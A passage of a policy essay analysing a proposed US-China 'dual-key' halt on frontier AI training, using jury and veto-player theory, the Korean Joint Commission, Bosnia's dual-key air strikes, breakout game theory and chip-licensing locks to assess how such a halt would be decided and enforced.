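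The arithmetic also depends on each government being able to judge a frontier model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the officials who understand model testing are not the ones with power. The largest group of experts in the US government works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models under voluntary arrangements with the companies and has no say over their release. In April 2026, the White House pushed out the center's new head after four days. China has many agencies with some claim to jurisdiction, but no frontier-AI evaluator with clear authority. Until that changes, the actual error rates may be higher than 20% and 30%.

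A second key could make the first government careless. An understaffed agency may skip a difficult test if it expects the other country to run it. If both governments cut corners and each wrongly approved unsafe training 45% of the time, both would approve it about 20% of the time, the same rate as one careful government acting alone.

### Would each government vote on its own evidence?

Political scientists have found a subtler problem with rules that require everyone to agree. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer modelled a jury that can convict only unanimously. Each juror wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and privately receives a piece of evidence that is more likely to be right than wrong.

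When a conviction must be unanimous, one juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror whose evidence points to innocence can therefore reason that, if the vote matters, the other eleven have probably seen evidence of guilt and are unlikely to be wrong. The juror may then vote to convict. When enough jurors reason like this, a unanimous jury can convict innocent people more often than a majority-rule jury would, and adding jurors does not bring the risk down to zero.

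Under a dual-key rule, a vote to resume corresponds to a vote to convict. This example uses the same illustrative error rates as before and assumes that, before any tests, the training is as likely to be safe as unsafe. A government whose own test goes badly should put the chance that the training is safe at about 27%. If it knows that the other government's test went well, the chance rises to about 57%. With eleven favourable results from other governments, the chance would be well above 99%, and the government's own bad result would hardly change it.

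With only one other government, the distortion mostly disappears. A government would approve after a bad test only if it could accept a 43% chance that the training was unsafe. It is hard to imagine a government accepting that risk if it had joined a halt because it feared a catastrophe. Even if both governments required only better-than-even odds of safety, each would approve after a bad result only about 9% of the time in the model's equilibrium. Their joint rate of wrongful approval would rise from 4% to about 7.4%, while wrongful blocks would fall from 51% to 47%. The problem Feddersen and Pesendorfer identified would become more serious if the Executive Council gained many more members.

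The jurors also vote without comparing evidence. Two governments could show each other their results before voting, so neither would have to guess what the other had seen.

Under the same numbers, even if both governments' tests go well, the chance that the training is safe is only about 92%. A government that required 95% would refuse every time, correctly by its own standard. With tests this weak, two careful governments would never resume training, so better tests may matter more than any change to the voting rule.

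### What if the two governments want different things?

George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) considers actors who want different policies, unlike Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors, who all want the right verdict. He defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Adding a veto player can shrink the set of changes that everyone would accept but cannot enlarge it, and the set tends to shrink as the players' preferences move further apart.

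Suppose the current limit is 10^24 FLOP and each government prefers limits closer to its ideal, measured in powers of ten. If the ideal is 10^26 for the United States and 10^25 for China, both prefer any limit between 10^24 and 10^26 to the current one. If China's ideal is 10^24, it will veto any increase, however much the United States wants one.

The result also depends on who makes the proposal. In the first case, the United States could propose a limit just under 10^26 and China would accept it, because that is slightly better for China than staying at 10^24. If China made the proposal, it would choose 10^25. In the MIRI draft, the Director-General makes the proposals, and so could influence the result considerably whenever the two governments left room for agreement. Adding a third member whose preferred limit lay between 10^25 and 10^26 would make no difference, because it would accept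 anything the other two both accept.

Tsebelis also counts vetoes inside countries. If Congress enforced the halt by statute, and lifting it required another statute, the House, the Senate and the president would ordinarily all have to agree before the United States could consent. China's leaders would face fewer formal obstacles, so they might end up waiting for the United States to decide.

Tsebelis's theory predicts when policy will be hard to change, not whether change would be good. A dual-key halt is meant to be hard to lift, but this becomes a problem when the two governments' preferences differ for reasons unrelated to safety.

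#### The leader and the follower

American laboratories have a seven-month lead and better chips, so they could begin larger runs than Chinese ones if both countries resumed on the same day. A Chinese official might therefore want to wait until China's chip industry had caught up, even if convinced by the tests that training was safe. An American official might want to resume quickly, before the advantage disappeared. Inspections could add to the hurry because they might leak sensitive information. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and also that their proposed agreement gives up the American technological lead.

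The preferences could also be the other way round. During the halt, American companies might profit from selling the best models anyone could legally use. They would then have reason to lobby for the ban to continue, while Chinese companies, with weaker products, would want to resume training. An outsider can't tell from the size of the lead alone which government will want to wait, but two governments in such different positions probably wouldn't want to resume on the same date.

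Finke expects this kind of pressure from outside government as well. Companies with money at stake would try to meet the formal conditions for resuming training regardless of the real danger, and other groups might spend money to keep the halt in place after it had served its purpose. Finke warns that if the conditions included a period without serious AI incidents, someone could cause an incident on purpose.

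#### Buying the second key

If resuming training were valuable to one government, the other could demand payment for its consent. Suppose resumption would be worth $100 billion to the United States and would cost China $30 billion in lost competitive position. Any US payment to China between those two figures would leave both better off than if the halt continued. China would have an incentive to exaggerate its losses, and it might hold out for payment even if it expected to gain from resumption. The government that could wait more comfortably would usually get the better price.

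In exchange for its consent, China could ask for looser American chip controls, lower tariffs, or a concession on Taiwan, such as fewer arms sales. The United States could make similar demands if China wanted to resume first. Neither government has proposed such a bargain, but the same officials handle AI and tariffs, so they would have the opportunity to link the two.

If one government demanded a concession in return for its consent, the effects would depend on the concession. A tariff cut can be reversed and has little to do with the danger of training. Chips would be an awkward concession because they would let the government that received them train larger models as soon as the halt ended. A concession on Taiwan might be impossible to undo, and it would fall on people who had no part in the bargain. It could also change which government controls the supply of AI chips, since Taiwan makes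 most of them.

Sheehan opposes even a mild version of this trade. He argues that the United States should walk away from the AI dialogue if Chinese officials only want to offer more safety work in return for looser chip controls, because a government that does safety work as a grudging concession won't do it well. The argument is stronger against a dual-key rule, where the concession would be the safety decision itself.

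The second key adds no protection when China sells its approval. If China approved regardless of its test results, the chance of wrongly approving unsafe training would return to 20%, the American error rate. If China sold its approval in half of all cases and voted honestly in the rest, the overall chance would be 12%, assuming the two countries' errors are independent.

Compensation can also be legitimate. If both governments honestly believed that training was safe but China would fall further behind, a promise to share some of the benefits could settle a real grievance. To help separate the two kinds of bargain, each government could record its technical findings before negotiating compensation, which would make it harder to change a finding in exchange for chips.

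### Korea: a joint commission that could not agree

In 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that neither would decide alone how to form a government for Korea. At the end of the Second World War, Soviet forces occupied the northern half of the country and American forces the southern half. At a conference in Moscow that December, the two powers and Britain agreed that a Joint Commission would help form a provisional government for the whole country.

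The commission had ten members, five from each military command. Its one-page founding agreement, which Benninghoff (1946) sent to Washington in *The Political Adviser in Korea (Benninghoff) to the Secretary of State*, contains no procedure for breaking a tie. Even changing the number of members required both commands to agree.

The commission was supposed to consult Korean parties and social organisations, but it never agreed on which ones. Many Korean groups opposed the plan to place the country under the temporary trusteeship of four foreign powers. The Soviet delegation refused to consult these groups, and the American delegation refused to exclude them. Shtykov (1946), in *General-Colonel T. Shtykov to Cde. V.M. Molotov*, gives the same account from the Soviet side. The commission held 24 meetings between 20 March and 6 May 1946. It then adjourned indefinitely, and a British minister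 told Parliament that the Soviet command had recalled its delegate (Hansard, 1947).

The two delegations tried again in May 1947, after an exchange between their governments. They invited 38 groups from the north and 422 from the south. *Joint Commission for Korea* (2009) records that the old dispute returned at the 37th meeting, on 2 July. Meanwhile, the American secretary of state and the Soviet foreign minister exchanged polite letters blaming each other.

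On 17 September 1947, the United States gave up on the commission and took the question to the United Nations, where it had more support. Soviet officials seem to have been surprised. According to the Wilson Center's *Failed Diplomacy*, one deputy foreign minister had just proposed a new joint assembly of Koreans and apparently thought a compromise was near. On 14 November, the General Assembly approved an American plan for elections, and the Soviet Union refused to take part in the vote. The north boycotted the elections of May 1948. The south became the Republic of Korea in August and the north became the Democratic People's Republic of Korea in September, and the two states were at war within two years.

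Each side blamed the other for the deadlock. In the United Nations' *Eighty-Seventh Meeting* (1947), the American delegate, John Foster Dulles, accused the Soviet Union of silencing the opponents of trusteeship. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied that the United States had ignored the Moscow agreement and left a compromise offer unanswered.

The dispute over which groups the commission should consult was really about who would govern Korea, since those groups would help form the government. The United States and China could argue similarly over which experts and tests should count, if each knew which conclusion they were likely to support. Two delegations of equal size, with nobody to settle these questions, could then spend years without examining the evidence.

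The Korean commission was supposed to create a government, so Korea had none of its own while the commission argued. Under a dual-key halt, by contrast, the ban would continue if the two governments disagreed. But Korea also shows how such a rule can fail in practice. Each occupying power controlled half of the country and eventually went ahead there without the other. The American and Chinese governments would likewise control their own data centres during a deadlock, and either might resume training without the other's consent. The outcome in Korea had many other causes, including the wider Cold War and rivalry among Koreans. The Wilson Center says the breakdown in diplomacy contributed greatly to the start of the Korean War, but it warns against reducing the war to a single cause.

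### Bosnia: two keys for an air strike

The phrase "dual key" appeared again during the war in Bosnia. The United Nations had peacekeepers on the ground, and NATO had the aircraft. From 1993, an air strike to protect the peacekeepers or the UN's "safe areas" needed approval from both organisations.

The two organisations faced different risks, because Bosnian Serb forces could capture UN soldiers but could rarely reach NATO's pilots. The Serb forces seized about 150 UN personnel after limited NATO strikes near Goražde in April 1994, and hundreds more after strikes in May 1995. The National Security Archive describes a cycle in which small strikes led to hostage-taking and then to negotiations, which apparently taught the Serb forces to press forward whenever nobody responded. Even after the last of the 1995 hostages were freed that June, the UN force commander, General Bernard Janvier, insisted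 on avoiding confrontation.

Serb forces attacked the safe area of Srebrenica on 6 July, and the Dutch peacekeepers there asked for air support the same day. Their superiors discouraged another request on 8 July and put off using aircraft on 10 July, according to the United Nations' *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999). On 11 July, after more confusion, NATO aircraft made a small attack, too late to stop the Serb forces from taking the town. Over the following days, those forces murdered about 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys.

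David Harland, who investigated these events for the United Nations, said the Dutch had asked for air support at least five times and Janvier had turned them down. Janvier told him he hadn't thought aircraft would be effective in that terrain. Harland still thought there was a case that the failure to use air power had contributed largely to the town's fall, and he blamed the UN's command structure, RFE/RL reported. Former officials who met in The Hague in 2015 agreed that the "cumbersome" dual-key system had hampered an effective response, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015).

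The system was one of several causes. The American, British and French governments disagreed about using force, and fear of more hostage-taking would have influenced any UN official who held the key. At Srebrenica, the main obstacle was the UN's own reluctance, since the requests its commanders rejected never became a dispute with NATO.

After a meeting of the allied governments in London on 21 July 1995, the UN transferred its key from its civilian officials to Janvier. On 28 August, a mortar shell killed dozens of people at a market in Sarajevo. Janvier was away, so the decision fell to General Rupert Smith, who had long argued for stronger action, and he approved strikes. NATO's air campaign began on 30 August and continued, with a pause, until 20 September. There were still two keys, but a different person held one of them, and the UN had also moved its most exposed soldiers out of reach.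 The number of vetoes may therefore matter less than who exercises them and what that person has to lose. For AI, China might use its key differently if a science agency held it than if its trade negotiators did.

The parallel with Bosnia is weakest on the consequences of delay. In Bosnia, the default was to do nothing while an army advanced, and people died within days. During an AI halt, the default is a ban on something both governments have agreed to treat as dangerous. A delay in lifting it would cost money and slow research, but it probably wouldn't bring an immediate disaster. Srebrenica is a better warning about emergencies during a halt. If someone discovered a dangerous training run, requiring both governments to agree before anyone could stop it would repeat the mistake made in Bosnia.

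The key-holders, the UN and NATO, also had members in common, including the United States, Britain and France, and were not competing for power. The United States and China are rivals, so they might find it harder to cooperate.

### Is delay the point?

Supporters of a halt want it to continue until both governments are satisfied, so they think the rule should allow either one to refuse, even if refusals cause a deadlock. An agreement that made refusal difficult would defeat that purpose. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might have to last for decades. Because nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe, they argue, governments should prepare for a long wait even if a shorter one turns out to be enough.

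This is a good answer to the claim that two vetoes would slow things down, but a weaker one to the claim that they could do so for the wrong reasons. Once training has become safe, further delay adds no safety and deprives people of whatever benefits the new models would have provided. A very long halt also has dangers. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If a secret project were getting closer to superintelligence each year, a government that refused to resume training to win better tariffs would be adding to the danger.

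The aim, then, is to make dishonest refusals harder without making honest ones harder too. Negotiators could try several devices.

#### Written reasons and deadlines

The MIRI draft lets an inspector withhold approval without giving reasons. The agreement could instead require a refusing government to name the risk that worried it, the evidence for that risk, and a result that would change its mind. Researchers could then work on that risk. The government would also find it harder to trade its approval for an unrelated concession, because it would look foolish if it demanded a particular test result and then accepted a tariff cut instead.

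The Korean case suggests that giving reasons is not enough. The two governments there gave plenty, but nobody had the authority to judge them. Secret testing would also make a refusal hard to explain, although it helps keep the two governments' judgments independent. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of frontier models. An American official who found something alarming in such a test might be unable to describe it to China.

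A deadline could require each government to answer within, say, ninety days. Silence would have to count as a refusal, because otherwise an overworked ministry could allow a dangerous run by missing the deadline. Under Finke's expiring halt, by contrast, delay would favour the government that wanted to train.

#### Small steps

Finke imagines raising the training limit gradually instead of lifting the halt in one decision. Tripling the limit four times would raise it from 10^24 to about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Each step would be worth about a year of improvement in training methods at recent rates. After each step, the governments could test the new models before deciding on the next increase, and a mistake might appear in a model that people could still control.

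Small steps lower the stakes of each refusal, which should make agreement easier, but they also require more decisions. With the illustrative error rates, four independent reviews would carry about a 15% chance of at least one wrongful approval, compared with 4% for a single review. Small steps would be safer overall only if the governments learned enough from each one to make fewer mistakes at the next, or if early mistakes did much less harm. Each step would also give a government another chance to demand something in return for its consent.

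#### An independent assessor

The governments could appoint a panel of scientists to judge whether training was safe, and give the panel and each government one vote, with any two votes enough to approve. Suppose each of the three had the same error rates as before, wrongly approving unsafe training 20% of the time and wrongly blocking safe training 30% of the time, and their errors were independent. Together they would wrongly approve unsafe training about 10% of the time and wrongly block safe training about 22% of the time. Both rates are lower than for one government alone. But the panel and one government could overrule the other government, so this would no longer be a dual-key rule, and a government that had insisted on a veto would be unlikely to accept it.

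An advisory panel would leave both vetoes intact. Finke says a government might reject the panel's advice because it weighs the risks differently, for example by caring more about unemployment and less about rogue AI, or because it is more cautious. Sheehan thinks regular talks between the two countries could help officials interpret such disagreements. Officials couldn't verify everything the other side told them, but they could often tell whether it had thought seriously about a risk.

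Finke also suggests giving the experts narrower questions. Before anyone applied to resume, the two governments could agree on a list of AI safety problems, similar to the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of seven questions in mathematics. The panel would report only on which problems researchers had solved. Washington and Beijing would first have to agree on the list and the panel's members, and they might get stuck there, as the Korean commission did over whom to consult. Even if they agreed, either could refuse to resume after the panel had declared every problem solved. It would then have to name a danger it had left off the list, or let the other government conclude that it was waiting for a better offer.

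## Would both governments keep to the arrangement?

If one government vetoes resumption, the other still has its chips and engineers and could begin the forbidden run anyway. A dual-key halt is therefore stable only if both governments always prefer keeping it to resuming training without the other's consent. That is hard to sustain over a long period, because a government that is content in the first year may feel differently in the sixth, when its chip industry has grown or it suspects the other side of cheating. If there were a 5% chance each year that at least one government would come to prefer resuming alone, the chance of that happening within ten years would be about 40%.

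### When would a breakout pay?

Suppose staying in the halt is worth 10 to a government. A successful breakout is worth 50, because the government gets a powerful model before its rival can respond. A breakout that the rival detects in time to stop is worth −30, because the government gets no model and faces sanctions and perhaps sabotage. If the chance of success is p, a breakout is worth 50p − 30(1 − p) on average. This is more than the 10 from staying in the halt whenever p is above 50%.

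This government considers only the risk of getting caught, but one that joined the halt because it feared a catastrophe would also consider the danger of succeeding. Suppose it values a catastrophe at −500, and a catastrophe can happen only if the breakout succeeds, since a run stopped halfway produces no finished model. If the government puts the chance that a successful breakout causes a catastrophe at 5%, the expected loss of 25 reduces the value of success from 50 to 25. Breaking out is then better than staying only if the chance of success exceeds about 73%. At a 10% chance of catastrophe, even certain success would be worth 0, which is less than the value of staying.

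| Believed chance that the new model causes a catastrophe | Chance of success above which a breakout pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 73% |
| 8% or more | It never pays |

All these numbers are invented, and other numbers give very different answers. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a belief among American officials that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across all kinds of thinking) will gain a "decisive strategic advantage." The essay regards this belief as dangerous. A government that held it might value a successful breakout at 500 instead of 50. It would break out even if it saw only an 8% chance of success and a 10% chance of catastrophe.

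The same essay argues that neither country would let the other get there first without responding, possibly with cyber or physical attacks on data centres. If the penalty for getting caught were 100 instead of 30, the original 50% threshold would rise to 73%. Fear of retaliation can therefore make the halt more stable, although it does so by making any breakout more likely to end in war.

#### Suspecting the other side

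In the model so far, the rival keeps to the arrangement. If a government instead sees a 20% chance that its rival will secretly break out and succeed, staying in the arrangement becomes less attractive. Being beaten would lower its payoff by 40, and its share of the same 5% risk of catastrophe would lower it by another 25. Staying is then worth −5 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 65). If breaking out first would stop the rival from doing so, it becomes the better choice once its chance of success exceeds about 45%, down from 73%.

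Fear of AI restrains a government only while it believes that its rival is holding back too. Inspections help by making cheating riskier and by letting an honest government prove that it isn't cheating. Catching violators would not be enough if innocent governments remained under suspicion.

#### How long would a breakout take?

A breakout succeeds if the model is finished before anyone can stop it, so the chance of success depends on how many chips the government uses and how easily others can find them. Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably locate sites with around 10,000. At 1,000 they are unsure, and below 100 they expect the search to become quite difficult. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, the training times would be:

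| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100 | 8 years | 80 years |

A cluster small enough to hide would take years to train a model much larger than existing ones, unless better training methods cut the computation needed. A larger cluster could work quickly but would be visible, so its owner would have to rely on finishing within a month or so, before the other government had decided what to do. Satellites and inspectors address the risk of a hidden cluster, while stopping a visible one depends mainly on how fast the other government can respond.

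People working on a secret project could also reveal it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the researchers critical to frontier development number in the hundreds, and their draft would offer asylum to anyone who reports a violation. If 200 people worked on a secret project and each had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 87%. A government could try to select only loyal staff, but it would have few qualified researchers to choose from.

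If the United States broke out of the arrangement, its first large model would probably be ahead of everything in China. If China broke out, its laboratories would first have to make up a lag of about seven months, and the United States, once alerted, could also resume training, with more chips. The United States therefore has the better chance of a successful breakout, but China may have less reason to stay, particularly once it can make its own advanced chips instead of buying them.

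A country might also violate the halt without its national government deciding to. When China's central government ordered cuts in air pollution in the 2010s, local officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries, until the central government sent its own inspection teams. A provincial government might shield a prized AI laboratory in the same way. An American company might split a forbidden training run into parts and tell the US government that each was legal. The other government would see the violation and might not believe that its counterpart had known nothing about it.

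### What each side would object to

Nobody has formally asked either government to accept the other's veto over resuming training, so no official has had reason to reject one. The closest evidence is both governments' statements on whether to slow AI development at all.

#### American objections

On 8 September, Bessent dismissed a pause, saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Taken literally, he was objecting to pausing alone, and a Chinese halt that Americans could verify would answer him. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank that favours talks on the pace of development, notes that this optimistic reading may be wrong and that Chinese cooperation might change nothing.

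Bessent's remarks in November support the pessimistic reading. According to Lawder and Chiacu, he argued that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using. Yeniçağ's *Çin'den ABD'li teknoloji devlerinin yapay zeka çağrısına sert analiz* ("Sharp analysis from China of US tech giants' AI call") attributes Trump's opposition to a slowdown to the same wish to stay ahead of China. A government that sees its lead as a defence would lose something even if both sides honoured the halt.

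A Chinese veto would make the objection stronger. An American company that had satisfied every American regulator would still need Beijing's consent and would have to open its data centre to Chinese inspectors. Many in Congress already accuse Chinese companies of stealing American technology and would be unlikely to welcome either requirement.

In return, the veto would let the United States stop a Chinese training run outright instead of only slowing it with export controls. But an American official who expects to win the race has little use for that power.

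In the best-known American call to slow down, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in September that the industry should pace its development and that Washington should seek Beijing's cooperation. Even so, he did not propose equality, and wanted the United States to keep a strong technological advantage through strict chip export controls, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg.

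#### Chinese objections

Beijing reacted badly to the second half of Amodei's proposal. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said fearmongering and confrontation would obstruct the global governance of AI. A column in the state-run Global Times called the proposal part of a "quiet" AI cold war, according to the Russian news site The Insider, citing The Washington Post. The column claimed the proposal's real purpose was to slow China's development, preserve American dominance and exclude China from making the rules.

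Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in a journal published under the country's internet regulator that some countries use their advantages in AI to restrict others' access to advanced technology while claiming to protect national security. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

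A second key would give China little reason to complain of exclusion, because training could not resume without its consent. In late August, a post from the state broadcaster, China Central Television, set two conditions for talks with the United States: the two governments should distinguish genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and Washington should first prove that any rules bind its own companies equally. A dual-key halt would meet the second condition better than almost any other arrangement, because a Chinese official could stop an American company's training run.

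China also has a selfish reason to want a veto over American training. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party probably fears an uncontrollable model from a hurried American laboratory more than one from its own companies, which it thinks it can manage. A rogue system that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's hold on power. If Chinese leaders see it this way, they would value the veto highly.

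#### Would a halt freeze the American lead?

The fear of being stuck behind is harder to answer. Americans worry that a halt would give away their lead, while Chinese commentators worry that it would make that lead permanent. These fears conflict, but the terms of the MIRI draft suggest that each is partly justified.

The limit on training would stop the United States from extending its lead and would leave China little chance of closing the gap. The restrictions on chips may matter more. Article VIII restricts research that advances the manufacture of AI chips or makes them more powerful. A country with the best chip industry can accept that more easily than one that is years behind. The text doesn't specify whether a Chinese manufacturer would break the rule by developing capabilities that a Taiwanese manufacturer already has. Under Article VI, sales of chip-making equipment between members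 need the Executive Council's consensus, so the United States could also block any sale that would help China catch up.

A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to ask for an exception that let China's chip industry reach the existing standard. An American negotiator would notice that this exception would give China more chips for a breakout. Technical drafting can't remove this conflict, because the factories that would put China on a more equal footing would also make it more dangerous.

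### Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 6 February 1922, Japan accepted a lower limit on its fleet than the United States and the British Empire, and it remained under that limit for more than a decade before leaving the treaty. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships, the largest warships, while Japan could keep 315,000 tons, or 60% as much. The treaty also limited the fleets of France and Italy.

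Many Japanese naval officers had wanted 70%, which they thought was the least that would let them defeat an American fleet in the western Pacific. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the delegation, accepted 60% because he knew that the United States was richer and that its shipyards could outbuild Japan's by a much wider margin if there were no limits. The United States and Britain also promised Japan that they would not build new fortifications or naval bases across much of the western Pacific.

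This calculation didn't last. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and in 1933 announced that it was leaving the League of Nations, and officers who resented the ratio gained control of the navy. On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty. Article XXIII required two years' notice and allowed the treaty to end no earlier than 31 December 1936, and one country's notice ended it for all five. In November 1937, Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

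A country that is behind will sometimes accept an unequal bargain if it expects to fall further behind without one. China's leaders might accept a halt for the same reason if they thought the United States was about to pull far ahead. They would be less likely to accept one if they expected to catch up, and some Americans think they do expect this. Japan's departure also had causes that a fairer ratio might not have removed, including its government's decision to pursue conquest.

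The Washington Naval Treaty set unequal limits, which made them easy for Japanese nationalists to attack. An AI halt would give both countries the same limit of 10^24 FLOP, which might be easier to defend in public, although the two would still be unequal in what they already had. Training runs are harder to watch than battleships, however. The treaty had no inspectors, and Japan built cruisers that exceeded its limits, but a battleship took years to build and the other navies had two years' warning. A government that broke an AI halt with 100,000 chips might have a new model in a month.

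### What would make the second key bind?

Finke assumes the weakest version of the arrangement, in which each government promises not to resume training without the other's consent, but neither can switch off the other's data centres. The main reason to comply is the damage a violation would do to a country's reputation. Reputation matters most to a government that expects to keep trading with others, and Finke is unsure whether countries with advanced AI would still gain much from trading with countries that lack it. The promise is therefore least likely to restrain a government that expects a decisive advantage, since it might not care what its former partners thought.

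Finke contrasts this with a more favourable version, in which the members hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure. That is closer to how the original dual key worked.

#### The keys to the Thor missiles

The Royal Air Force operated sixty dual-key Thor missiles at bases in England between 1958 and 1963, while American officers kept custody of the nuclear warheads.

The British–American dual-key arrangement kept either country from launching the missiles alone because each controlled something the other needed. Britain had the bases and crews, and the United States had supplied the missiles and owned the warheads. If relations had broken down completely, British soldiers could presumably have overpowered one American officer and taken the key. But they would have had to attack an ally, and Washington would have learned at once that something was wrong.

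The two keys covered only the sixty Thor missiles. Britain had bombers and nuclear weapons of its own, and the United States had a much larger force elsewhere, so either could have started a nuclear war without turning a Thor key. An AI lock would have the same limitation. If the United States and China could control 90% of the world's AI chips, anyone resuming frontier training without joint consent would use the other 10%.

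A lock on AI chips would also have to work between rivals. Neither the United States nor Britain wanted to launch a Thor missile in peacetime, so for five years neither had to withhold its key to stop the other. If the United States and China deadlocked over ending a halt, one government would want to use its own computers every day, and the other would be stopping it.

#### Inspectors

The simplest way to enforce the second key physically is to station inspectors in the data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that many of the ideal technical tools for verification don't exist yet, but that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often take their place. The MIRI draft follows this approach. Governments would have 120 days to move every sizeable cluster into declared facilities and would update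 their list of chips at least every 90 days. Inspectors would monitor the facilities continuously.

An inspector who withholds a signature can't stop the host government from resuming training, because the host can expel the inspector and begin anyway. But the other government would then know what was happening, so the inspector mainly keeps the host from breaking the arrangement in secret. With 100,000 chips in the building, the other government would have about four weeks to respond before the run reached 10^26 FLOP.

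#### A licence that expires every thirty days

Chips that stop working without permission would make a quick response unnecessary. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a design in which each AI chip carries a second, secure processor that would let outsiders verify what the chip had done and what it would be able to do in future. The MIRI draft mentions a simpler possibility, chips with hardware locks that need continuing approval from several countries.

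Suppose every AI chip in both countries needs a new licence every 30 days, and each licence needs both an American and a Chinese digital signature. An American company starts a forbidden run just after its licences are renewed, and Chinese inspectors notice three days later. Beijing can't cancel the current licences, but it refuses to sign the next ones, so the chips stop working when the current licences expire on the thirtieth day.

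By then, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could have done about 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the Strict Threshold. A weekly licence would cut this to about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Even a daily licence would allow 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the threshold. Such licences would therefore end a long breakout but leave time for a short one, unless inspectors could also interrupt the run.

The larger difficulty is that the same chips also run the models people already use to write software, translate documents and answer customers. If an American data centre used a tenth of its chips for a forbidden training run and Beijing refused to renew the site's licences, the other nine-tenths would stop too. If Beijing refused to renew the licences of all American sites, most of the country's AI services would shut down within a month, disrupting the hospitals, banks and offices that depend on them.

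A threat this severe might deter a breakout, but both governments would also be strongly tempted to use it in other disputes. The two countries' trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Washington already restricts the chips that China can buy, and Beijing has responded by limiting exports of critical minerals. With monthly licences, each government would have twelve chances a year to switch off the other's AI industry over tariffs. Knowing that the other could do the same might deter both of them, or a bad quarrel might end with both countries' systems switched off.

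Finer control would make the lock less dangerous. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, so engineers could slow the connections between chips until they were fast enough only for running models. A secure processor might eventually do this through software, letting a chip run approved models but not join a large training run. A government could then refuse the licence to train models without affecting the licence to run them.

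The technology for locking chips is not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that locks able to resist a competent state would take two to five years to develop, and they think engineers could add them to existing chips in another one or two years. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) also describes the technology as a proposal with technical challenges left to solve. Both governments would also have to trust the finished locks. Chinese engineers would have to make sure that a lock designed in California had no hidden switch that worked only for the US government, and American engineers would have to do the same for locks on Chinese chips.

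#### Shut-off switches and data centres abroad

Scher and colleagues suggest two other devices for discouraging withdrawal, though they leave both out of their draft. One is a set of mutual "killswitches" that would let either government permanently disable the other's clusters. Under a licence, the chips stop unless a new signature arrives, whereas a killswitch leaves them running until somebody uses it. A killswitch would therefore cause less trouble if a ministry missed a deadline, but a government planning a breakout could try to cut the cable or jam the signal first. Under a licence, blocking the signal that way would stop the chips.

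A permanent switch would also give each government a reason to act first in a crisis, if each could destroy the other's AI capacity in an afternoon and feared losing its own. A switch that turned the chips off for a month would be much less frightening, and a government that used it by mistake could apologise and turn them back on.

The governments could also move important data centres to third countries. If either government broke out of the arrangement, the host country's police could block its access to the chips, and the host could confiscate or destroy the equipment. But the hosts would then hold something very like a third key, and neither the United States nor China would send its military systems abroad, which might include enough chips for a breakout.

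In the breakout model, if hardware locks reduced the chance of a successful breakout to 20%, the suspicious government described earlier would stay, because it would break out only if that chance were above 45%. The government that values success at 500 would still break out, because its threshold is 8%. Locks can compensate for a good deal of mistrust, but they can't deter a government that values success enough to accept almost any risk.

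### Who would rule against a key-holder?

Suppose American satellites detect unexplained electricity demand at an undeclared site in western China, and Washington suspects a secret training run. Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, the United States notifies the Chinese government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If Washington doesn't believe the explanation, it can ask for a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit the site at short notice.

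Article X requires the consensus of the Executive Council for such an inspection. The Council's only members are the accusing government and the accused, and the article doesn't require the accused to abstain. Either China or the United States could therefore block an inspection of itself by voting no.

The later steps have the same weakness. Article XI allows the Council to impose more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions, but only after it has determined that there was a violation. If that determination counts as a "proactive" decision, as it probably does, it needs the violator's vote. Article VII foresees a remote control that would let the Council disable chips when nobody can verify how their owner is using them. The Council acts by consensus, so a government would have to agree to have its own chips disabled. The Technical Body could order the hardware off instead,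 but either member can veto its decisions.

These rules should work well enough against a smaller country, because neither Council member would have much reason to protect it, but they fail against the United States and China, the two governments most able to build a dangerous model.

#### Acting alone

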